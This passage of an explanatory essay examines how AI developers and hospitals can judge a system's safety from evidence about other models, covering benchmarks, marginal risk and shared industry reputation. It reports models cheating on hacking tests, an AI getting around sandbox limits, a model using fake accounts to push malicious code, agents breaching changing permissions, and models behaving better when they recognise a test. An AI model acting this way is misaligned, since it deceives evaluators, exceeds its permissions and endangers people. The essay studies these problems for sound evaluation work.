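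A reasonable compromise would be to keep the exemption for risks limited mainly by a model's capability, such as help with weapons, but to require some outside testing of a model's behaviour before exempting it for loss of control. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, as METR's reviewers thought was true of Anthropic's models, a less capable model with the same safeguards should be safe too.

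No developer seems to have invoked the rule publicly in 2026. This is weak evidence of how often companies use it, because the justification goes to the AI Office and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, developers don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify. The Commission also couldn't enforce the AI Act against these models until 2 August 2026. The AI Office could help by publishing a list of exempted models with their reference models, which need not reveal anything confidential.

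### Model cards that rely on earlier models

Developers were already relying on tests of their earlier models without referring to the Code. They describe these tests in model cards or system cards, which are reports they publish about a model's abilities and safety.

The best reason to reuse a result is that the weights are the same. In 2025 OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which uses the same model with several lines of reasoning run in parallel, because it judged the original results to be strong proxies. That judgment is probably right for what the model refuses to do. It is less certain for capabilities, since the extra computation is meant to help the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

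OpenAI gave a different reason in September 2026 for doing less testing on GPT-6 Luna. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI skipped the Critical tests in biology for Luna because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every High test, and Sol had already stayed below the thresholds on the Critical tests. This reasoning resembles the EU's condition on benchmark scores, except that OpenAI used it to decide which further tests to run.

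The argument assumes that a model that does worse on the easier tests also does worse on the harder ones. OpenAI's own results suggest this is only roughly true.

| Critical test in biology | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | 0.600 or more | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Function of a protein | 0.60 or more | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
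| Entry of a coronavirus into cells | 0.75 or more | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 or less | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the threshold on the last test, and GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than Astra on two of the others. These differences are mostly small, and no model crossed a threshold. Skipping the tests for Luna was probably safe because GPT-5.6 Sol was somewhat below the threshold on all four. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been just below a threshold, Luna's worse results on easier tests would have been weak evidence that Luna was below it too.

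The refusal results show why OpenAI still had to test Luna's safeguards separately. OpenAI had compared Luna's capability with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models differed in how often they gave unsafe answers to the most severe biology prompts. The rate was 1.5% for Luna and 5.7% for Sol, while Astra's was 0.2%.

OpenAI's "dots", launched the same month, are agents that run on Astra and keep working for long periods. OpenAI relied on Astra's results for dots' biological and cyber capabilities, and added tests for what was new. Because dots read incoming email on their own, OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated inboxes, and none succeeded. If every email counts as an independent test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 5,500 for the success rate. If emails in the same inbox tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 tests, and the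 rule gives an upper bound of 3% for the share of inboxes that would suffer a successful attack.

Another new test did find a problem that results for single tasks would not have revealed. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which their permissions changed, often without anyone telling them. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate breach of those permissions, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7% of runs did.

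Retesting an updated model can also reveal that something has got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna released in ChatGPT that August. OpenAI repeated its capability tests and kept the same risk levels and safeguards. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

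Anthropic makes similar comparisons after testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a wide range of tests and concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons also affect what Anthropic has to publish, because its own policy requires a new discussion of risk when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to do this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had called that model significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so the dispute was about when the discussion was due. For a model that is only somewhat more capable, outsiders would first have to argue about what "significantly" means.

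Some model cards reuse only descriptions from another model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach, known limitations and acceptable uses, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card does the same with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These references don't mean that Google skipped any tests, but they leave readers to work out whether a limitation listed for the older model still applies.

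A developer's weakest reason for pointing to another model is that the one it is releasing isn't its best. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks. That GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 suggests it is no more dangerous only if its safeguards are as good, and nobody outside the company could check that without a report.

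### Marginal risk

When a developer compares its model with a rival's, it usually argues about marginal risk, which is how much a release would increase expected harm per year compared with the products now available. A dangerous model can have a marginal risk near zero if an equally dangerous one is already available. The argument uses the rival's model only as a baseline, so it doesn't require that model to be safe.

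The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) used this reasoning in its comments on the first draft of the EU Code. It objected that the draft prioritised cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons despite little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much risk compared with other technologies. It wanted developers to spend their limited resources on better-documented harms to fundamental rights. The final Code kept both risks on its list. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, so a judgement about marginal risk can go out of date in less than two years.

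The Code uses marginal risk itself in one place. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights from thieves, but not if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. That model can be a rival's, and the developer doesn't need to see inside it or show that it is safe. The reasoning is sound for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But a stolen model might be better at one dangerous task even if it is worse overall, and the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare.

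OpenAI made the best-known comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so OpenAI first trained its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Even then the model didn't reach the High level in either. OpenAI also compared it with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which came close to it on most of the biology tests without any such training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

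The comparison put OpenAI's own model at a disadvantage, because the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same dangerous training. OpenAI also didn't need to rely on the comparison alone, because it had found that its model was below the High level. If gpt-oss-120b had reached that level, the comparison might still have shown a small marginal risk, but it would then have been an argument for releasing a dangerous model. Two months later, OpenAI published two models built on gpt-oss for classifying content. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares them with the underlying gpt-oss models instead of with rivals, so the comparison shows what the extra training changed.

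How much risk a release adds depends largely on how people can get the baseline model. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected industry partners because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers, where it can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. If those measures work, attackers can't use GPT-5.5's full abilities, so releasing Mythos widely with weaker filters would add a lot of risk even though the two models scored similarly. A rival's open-weight model is a firmer baseline because nobody can withdraw it after release.

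### Clauses about what rivals do

Several developers have policies that let them change their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists this version as current in mid-2026.

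Anthropic's policy had a similar clause from October 2024. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

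These clauses respond to a real problem. Suppose one company blocks 99% of dangerous requests, while a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks none. Attackers will use the rival's model, so the first company's filters prevent little harm but still annoy biologists and security researchers who have legitimate questions. A company that keeps strict filters no matter what may also lose its customers to the rival.

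But relaxing the filters is harmless only if attackers would otherwise have switched to the rival's model. Some won't have the skills or equipment to run an open-weight model, and the rival may later add filters or withdraw its product. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival blocks nothing, a filter that stops 10% of dangerous requests meets that condition. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. If OpenAI does relax its filters, a third company with a similar clause could cite both OpenAI and the rival.

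### How small additions add up

Suppose attackers break into hospital computer systems 100 times a year, and a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10 successful attacks a year to what existing products make possible. In one year, developers release twelve models. Each is a little better at finding security flaws than anything before it, and each adds exactly 10 successful attacks a year.

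| Release | Attacks per year before | Attacks per year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Sixth | 150 | 160 | 6.7% |
| Twelfth | 210 | 220 | 4.8% |

Every developer has kept to the rule, but attacks have more than doubled. The later releases look safer in percentage terms because the earlier ones raised the baseline. If the regulator had measured everything against the original 100 and allowed 20 extra attacks in total, the first two releases would have used up the allowance. The third developer would have had to add safeguards that cut its contribution to zero.

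Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning can reply that most releases aren't like this. An attacker needs only one good model, so a twelfth model that merely matches the eleventh adds almost nothing. They can also say that blocking the twelfth release wouldn't prevent the 110 extra attacks from the first eleven. If hospitals could use the twelfth model to find and fix their own security flaws, blocking it because the total is already too high might lead to more attacks. Someone deciding on a single release should look at what that release changes.

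The reply is right about a single release, but only if the other releases will happen anyway. Suppose A and B each plan to release the same dangerous model next month, and releasing either or both would raise attacks from 100 to 150 a year. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each correctly calculates that its own release will add nothing. If both go ahead, there are 50 more attacks a year, and neither company has counted any of them. A regulator that could hold back both models would have to compare the world with both releases to the world with neither.

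## Shared benchmarks: giving every system the same test

A developer that compares its model with a rival's usually chooses the tests itself. A shared benchmark is a test that somebody else chooses and that many developers' systems take under the same conditions. If B's agent takes the test, the hospital has a result for that agent and needn't assume that it behaves like A's. The hospital still has to rely on evidence from earlier systems, but only for the belief that the test measures safety.

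Suppose ten older agents took a test before hospitals deployed them, and each then had serious failures at about a hundredth of the rate at which it had failed test items. B's agent fails 1% of the items, so a hospital expects about 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks. That estimate applies a ratio measured on the other ten agents to B's score. If B's agent is the first that can tell a test from real work, it might have the same score but a ratio of a tenth, which would mean 1 serious failure in 1,000 tasks.

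### AILuminate

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. The benchmark sends a chatbot single prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Other AI models judge the answers, and the score is the percentage of them that break the benchmark's rules.

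MLCommons converts the score into a grade, mostly by comparing it with a reference system's score. The reference is the second-best score among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion weights. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 named systems tested in English.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | 0 |
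| Very Good | At most half the reference's share | 4 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share | 8 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share | 2 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share | 1 |

All 15 systems date from 2024, so a hospital choosing an agent in December 2026 won't find a current model among them. The grades also don't represent fixed levels of safety, because the same score earns a lower grade as small open-weight models improve.

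A grade of "Good" can also be a low bar. Under MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, a system can break the rules in up to 23.1% of its answers and still be graded "Good". That limit implies that the reference system broke them in about 15%. MLCommons tested 39 systems with and without attacks, and 35 got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. It withheld the systems' names, so a buyer can learn that jailbreaks are a common weakness but not how a particular product did. MLCommons also warns that the draft still makes too many grading errors for high-stakes decisions.

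Newer results wouldn't settle the hospital's question either. AILuminate tests single answers to single prompts, without tools, and it doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice. A chatbot can break the benchmark's rules by giving medical advice without a disclaimer, but not simply by naming the wrong dose.

### What makes two scores comparable

The test items have to stay secret, or developers can prepare for them. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. It also keeps its combination of grading models secret, because a developer could use the same combination to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the hidden prompts there, where the developer could see them. Regularly replacing the prompts limits the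 damage.

The test settings have to match those customers will use. Two Mistral models scored "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their output. MLCommons therefore forbids companies from advertising a result for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those it tested.

The same prompts can test some systems harder than others. An attack list developed against A's model will find A's weaknesses better than B's because, as Chang and colleagues found, the best attack on one model is often not the best on another. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the target and could raise their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Giving the attacker the same budget for each system, or measuring how much an attacker must spend to succeed, would be fairer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)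 takes the second approach. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Someone also has to check the grading models. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has much less effect on the grades, because the reference system's score contains the same error. But adding the same error to every score also makes different systems look more alike. Suppose the grading models catch every violation but also flag 3% of harmless answers, and the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers. Its measured score is then 4.9%. A system that breaks them in 1% deserves "Very Good", but it measures 4.0% and gets only "Good".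 A system that breaks them in 6% deserves "Poor", but it measures 8.8% and gets "Fair". MLCommons could estimate the error and correct the scores if people checked a random sample of answers.

A score should also come with its uncertainty. With 12,000 prompts, chance in the choice of prompts gives a score of 4% a margin of error of only about 0.35 percentage points either way. Ghosh and colleagues think grading errors matter more, and acknowledge that the resulting error band can cover more than one grade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, another shared set of tests. These close scores suggest that such tests may no longer be fine enough to separate the models.

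Buyers can't rely on developers to report the results. AI News notes that in the Index's table of responsible-AI benchmarks, only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. A developer that picks which results to publish will probably leave out the bad ones, so it is better for an outside tester to test every system.

### How the set-up changes a score

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a safety score depends on how a model is set up. It ran six leading models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, producing 60,112 scored results.

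Two kinds of scaffolding lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, but its effect differed greatly between models. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Someone who compared the two models without map-reduce and then deployed them with it would have misjudged the difference between them by 35.6 points.

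Much of this may have happened because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the model had to reply in its own words. Gringras found that this change of format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. Part of that gap comes from the grading, since a program can read a multiple-choice answer, while free text needs an AI judge.

Scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure understates the importance of scaffolding, because single pass/fail results vary so much that a 7-point drop in one of four set-ups would account for only about half a percent of the variation. The 15.1% figure is partly due to some benchmarks being harder than others, which by itself wouldn't change the order of the models.

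Gringras also calculated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the study can't show whether a general safety ranking exists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) gives clearer evidence that such a ranking may not exist. It scored ten models on 26 benchmarks, and their order changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. A hospital should therefore look for a test of wrong prescriptions and ignore overall safety scores.

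### Agents that are harmless because they can't act

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight agents that operate smartphones. It collects 700 moments at which the next action matters for safety, such as when a page demands payment before a download, and its main results cover 684 of them. At each moment, an agent can take the safe action (for example, asking the user), take the unsafe one, or do neither, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

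| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | No unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |

AutoGLM mostly avoided harm by doing nothing relevant, and when it did act, one action in three was unsafe. A test that counted only harmful actions would still rank it second safest of the eight systems, ahead of Gemini. If it became more skilled without improving its judgement, its rate of unsafe actions could rise from 9.5% to about 33%.

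Across the eight agents, general skill with phones correlated at 0.906 with how often an agent did anything relevant, but at only 0.239 with how often its relevant actions were safe. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. An experiment gives more direct evidence that inability can look like safety. When the researchers removed the screenshots from a subset of cases, so that the agents couldn't see the screen, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. MLCommons noticed something similar in a pilot test with images, where some open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the question.

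B's 300 clean tests could have the same explanation. If the agent sent an order in only 60 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 wrong order in 20, not 1 in 100. The hospital should ask how many requests the agent handled correctly as well as how many it got wrong.

### Passing by cheating

Tests of dangerous skills can make a model look more capable than it is. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises from a public benchmark called Cybench. The models could search the web for published solutions, and some looked for the answer in the test environment's files. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%). An earlier audit had found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs, partly because it used a narrower definition.

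The US standards agency NIST argues that a test score measures what it is meant to measure only if the model solved the task in a way the evaluator intended. By that standard, looking something up can be cheating even when nobody has forbidden it, though the word may seem harsh.

| Model | Passes, no instruction | Passes without cheating, no instruction | Passes without cheating, after an instruction not to cheat |
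|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed the same number of exercises, but Opus 4.8 falls far behind when passes that involved cheating are removed. Yet when told to solve the exercises honestly, it solved 20 without cheating, more than any other model, so it had apparently looked up answers to exercises it could solve itself. A score can therefore overstate a model's skill if it includes cheated passes or understate it if it leaves them out. Each model tried each exercise only once per instruction, so small differences mean little.

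These errors matter when a rule compares scores. The EU Code, for example, exempts a model that scores no higher than its reference model. If cheating inflated the reference model's score, a more capable model that cheated less could qualify for the exemption.

A stricter instruction that threatened automatic failure cut the share of tasks with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating. Blocking web access is more reliable, but it would affect some developers' models more than others. In AISI's tests, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around their sandbox's restrictions. Testers could also add impossible exercises, which a model can pass only by cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have built impossible versions of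 common benchmarks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when somebody is testing it may behave better than it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites a more informative figure on this from Anthropic's own report on the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For three other Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate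 of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose a model does no harm on items that it recognises as tests, and on all other items does harm at the same rate *u* as in real use. If it recognises a share *r* of the items, its measured rate is

*m* = (1 − *r*)*u*, so *u* = *m*/(1 − *r*).

A's and B's agents could both do harm on 1% of test items, but only on items they don't recognise as tests. If A's agent recognises 20% of the items and B's recognises 95%, their rates of harm in real use would be 1.25% and 20%, a 16-fold difference despite the same score. If a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, its score needs no correction, but the score alone can't show whether this is the case. Recognition also tends to grow with capability, so a test that worked on older models may be misleading on a new one.

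During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models are aware of the test.

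In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could harm them in ordinary use too.

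Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. They could then weaken the internal signals that represent a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. Evaluators can also measure recognition directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models could tell an evaluation from real deployment. A shared benchmark would be more useful if each score came with a measure of that ability. The hospital can make recognition harder by replaying real requests, since invented ones are often tidier than what patients write.

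### Contamination and training to the test

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. It distorts a safety score in the same way as recognition. If half of the items leaked and the model learned to handle all of them safely, its measured rate of harm is half the real one. Companies that write test prompts might also sell them to a developer as training data, so MLCommons forbids its suppliers to license the prompts to anyone else.

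A developer can train to the test even if the hidden prompts never leak. It could train its chatbot on the 12,000 practice prompts until the chatbot refused everything written in that style. The chatbot might still give a harmful answer to a real user who phrased the same request differently. Comparing the practice and hidden scores would reveal memorised prompts but not this problem, because both sets contain the same kind of prompt. To detect it, a tester would need new prompts from other writers or prompts from real users.

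MLCommons' rules discourage any technique that raises a system's score without making the system correspondingly safer. MLCommons can exclude or permanently ban systems whose developers break these rules, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations. The working group behind the benchmark includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Their involvement probably helps the industry accept the test, but it also gives those companies a say in how MLCommons tests their products.

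### What the hospital can conclude from a score

Inability to act, recognition of the test and contamination all make a system look safer than it is, so a bad safety score is hard to dismiss once somebody has checked by hand that the grading was correct. If B's agent sends wrong orders for 15 of 300 shared test requests and rival agents send one or two, the hospital can reject B's agent without knowing exactly how the test relates to real work.

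A shared benchmark can also rank systems on a specific hazard, if the tester runs each system in the form customers will use and the differences between systems are larger than the measurement errors. Detecting small differences takes many more tests. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 requests per system. With 300 requests per system, the expected difference is only three failures.

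No benchmark score can establish an upper bound on how often rare harm occurs in use. If a chatbot answered all 12,000 hidden AILuminate prompts without a violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 violation in 4,000 prompts. That bound would apply to further prompts of the same kind, but not to messages from patients or from an attacker who adapts. Even if it applied to the hospital's work, it would allow 12 failures in 50,000 tasks. More prompts would lower the bound, but they still wouldn't be a random sample of what patients ask.

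## Free-riding on another firm's safety record, and ways to prevent it

Tests and monitored trials cost money, and the firm that pays for them can't always keep the benefit to itself. If A's clean year makes hospitals more willing to buy agents in general, B sells more agents too. B is then free-riding, which means gaining from a safety record without sharing the cost. If A expects this, it may decide not to pay for the next record.

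### One firm pays and five benefit

Suppose five firms sell AI agents to hospitals, and the hospitals don't distinguish between the firms' products. A thorough test programme would cost one firm €10 million. Good results would bring in €20 million of new business, split evenly at €4 million per firm. The five together would be €10 million better off, but the firm that paid for the tests would lose €6 million. Each firm would rather let another do the testing, so none of them does it.

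One way to prevent free-riding is to make evidence count only for the firm that produced it. This doesn't help if the tester still gains only €4 million. It works if all the new customers go to the tested firm, which then makes a profit of €10 million. But a second firm can then test its own agent and take half of those customers.

| Firms that test | Profit of each tester if evidence counts for all five | Profit of each tester if evidence counts only for its owner | Profit of the five together |
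|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −€6 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| 2 | −€6 million | €0 | €0 |
| 3 | −€6 million | −€3.3 million | −€10 million |

With two programmes, the firms spend €20 million to win €20 million of business. Cheaper tests don't solve this, because if a programme cost €4 million, all five firms could run one before the last programme stopped making money, and together they would again spend everything they gained.

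How much of this is waste depends on how alike the agents are. If the five firms sold copies of one agent, the second programme would mostly repeat the first. If their agents differ as much as the models in Gray Swan's cheating tests, a hospital learns little about B's agent from a test of A's, and the second programme is worth having.

The firms could also split the bill. If all five paid €2 million, each would gain €2 million after costs, but a firm that refused to pay would gain €4 million as long as the others went ahead. If two refused, the other three would pay €3.3 million each and still make a small profit. If a third refused, the last two would abandon the programme, because each would have to pay €5 million for a gain of €4 million. An agreement among exactly three firms can therefore hold, because each knows that the programme would end if it withdrew. A very large firm may not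 need an agreement, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965. If one of the five had 60% of the market, it would gain €12 million and could pay the whole €10 million itself.

### When customers judge a whole industry

Shared trust also weakens a firm's reasons to avoid accidents. A firm that saves €5 million by checking its agent less carefully may expose the five firms to an expected loss of €20 million but bear only €4 million of it.

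Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled how a group gets such a shared reputation and why it is hard to lose. In the model, people see only part of a member's past, so they also use the group's past behaviour to decide how far to trust that member. They would ignore the group if they could see the member's whole past, but if they could see none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

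For example, suppose a hospital lets an agent work without a nurse only if it is at least 85% sure that the developer tests carefully, and suppose it finds out about half of the developers that don't. If 20 of 100 developers are careless, the hospital knows of no problem with 90 of them. Of those 90, 80 (89%) are careful, so it lets their agents work alone. If 40 are careless, only 60 of the remaining 80 (75%) are careful, so the hospital keeps the nurse for all of them. Developers then gain nothing from testing carefully, and more of them may stop. Better information would break this cycle. If the hospital found out about 90% of careless developers, it could be 94% sure of the rest, even when 40 of the 100 are careless.

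Tirole found that a single bad period can permanently damage a group's reputation. People who cheat when the temptation is briefly high spoil their records, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers then face the same suspicion, find that honesty doesn't benefit them, and cheat too. In Tirole's example, which he didn't present as a general result, a short crackdown doesn't reverse this. The newcomers suffer only because nobody can tell that they are new, whereas an AI developer founded after a scandal can at least prove when it was founded.

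King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar reasoning to companies in 2002. They called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that every farmer is tempted to overgraze. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King later looked for evidence of this commons in how the share prices of American chemical companies moved in the five days after an accident at another company's plant.

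Before 1984, an average accident at a chemical company cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. That year a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and afterwards the loss rose to about 1.1%. The loss became negligible after the American chemical industry launched a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Other industries have similar spillovers. Jarrell and Peltzman, whom Barnett and King cite, found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that made the faulty cars.

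The improvement after 1989 appeared mainly when the accident happened at a member of Responsible Care. But non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so a company could benefit without joining. Barnett and King checked whether investors had gradually become calmer as Bhopal receded, which could also have explained the improvement, and found no such trend. Still, comparing periods can't rule out every other change in the industry as the cause.

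### Responsible Care

Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors without making its members any cleaner. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it when the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry was falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature, but didn't need an outsider to check it.

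In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They added up each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect for a facility of that size in that line of business. By this measure, firms in the programme were dirtier than other firms in 1990 and improved more slowly afterwards.

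The second finding is less certain than the first. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. Still, none of the analyses found that membership helped.

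The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress without contributing its share. King and Lenox describe how a programme like this can act as a smoke screen. Outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, and a company that has an accident can use its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had expelled no member for failing to meet the requirements.

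Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to be members, as Olson's argument would predict, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data to study why companies take part. It found more support for the view that they wanted to keep a generally useful institution going than for the view that they wanted a benefit reserved for members.

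### Inspections at nuclear plants

American nuclear companies also discovered that the public judged them as one industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Its founding chairman described each operator as a hostage of every other.

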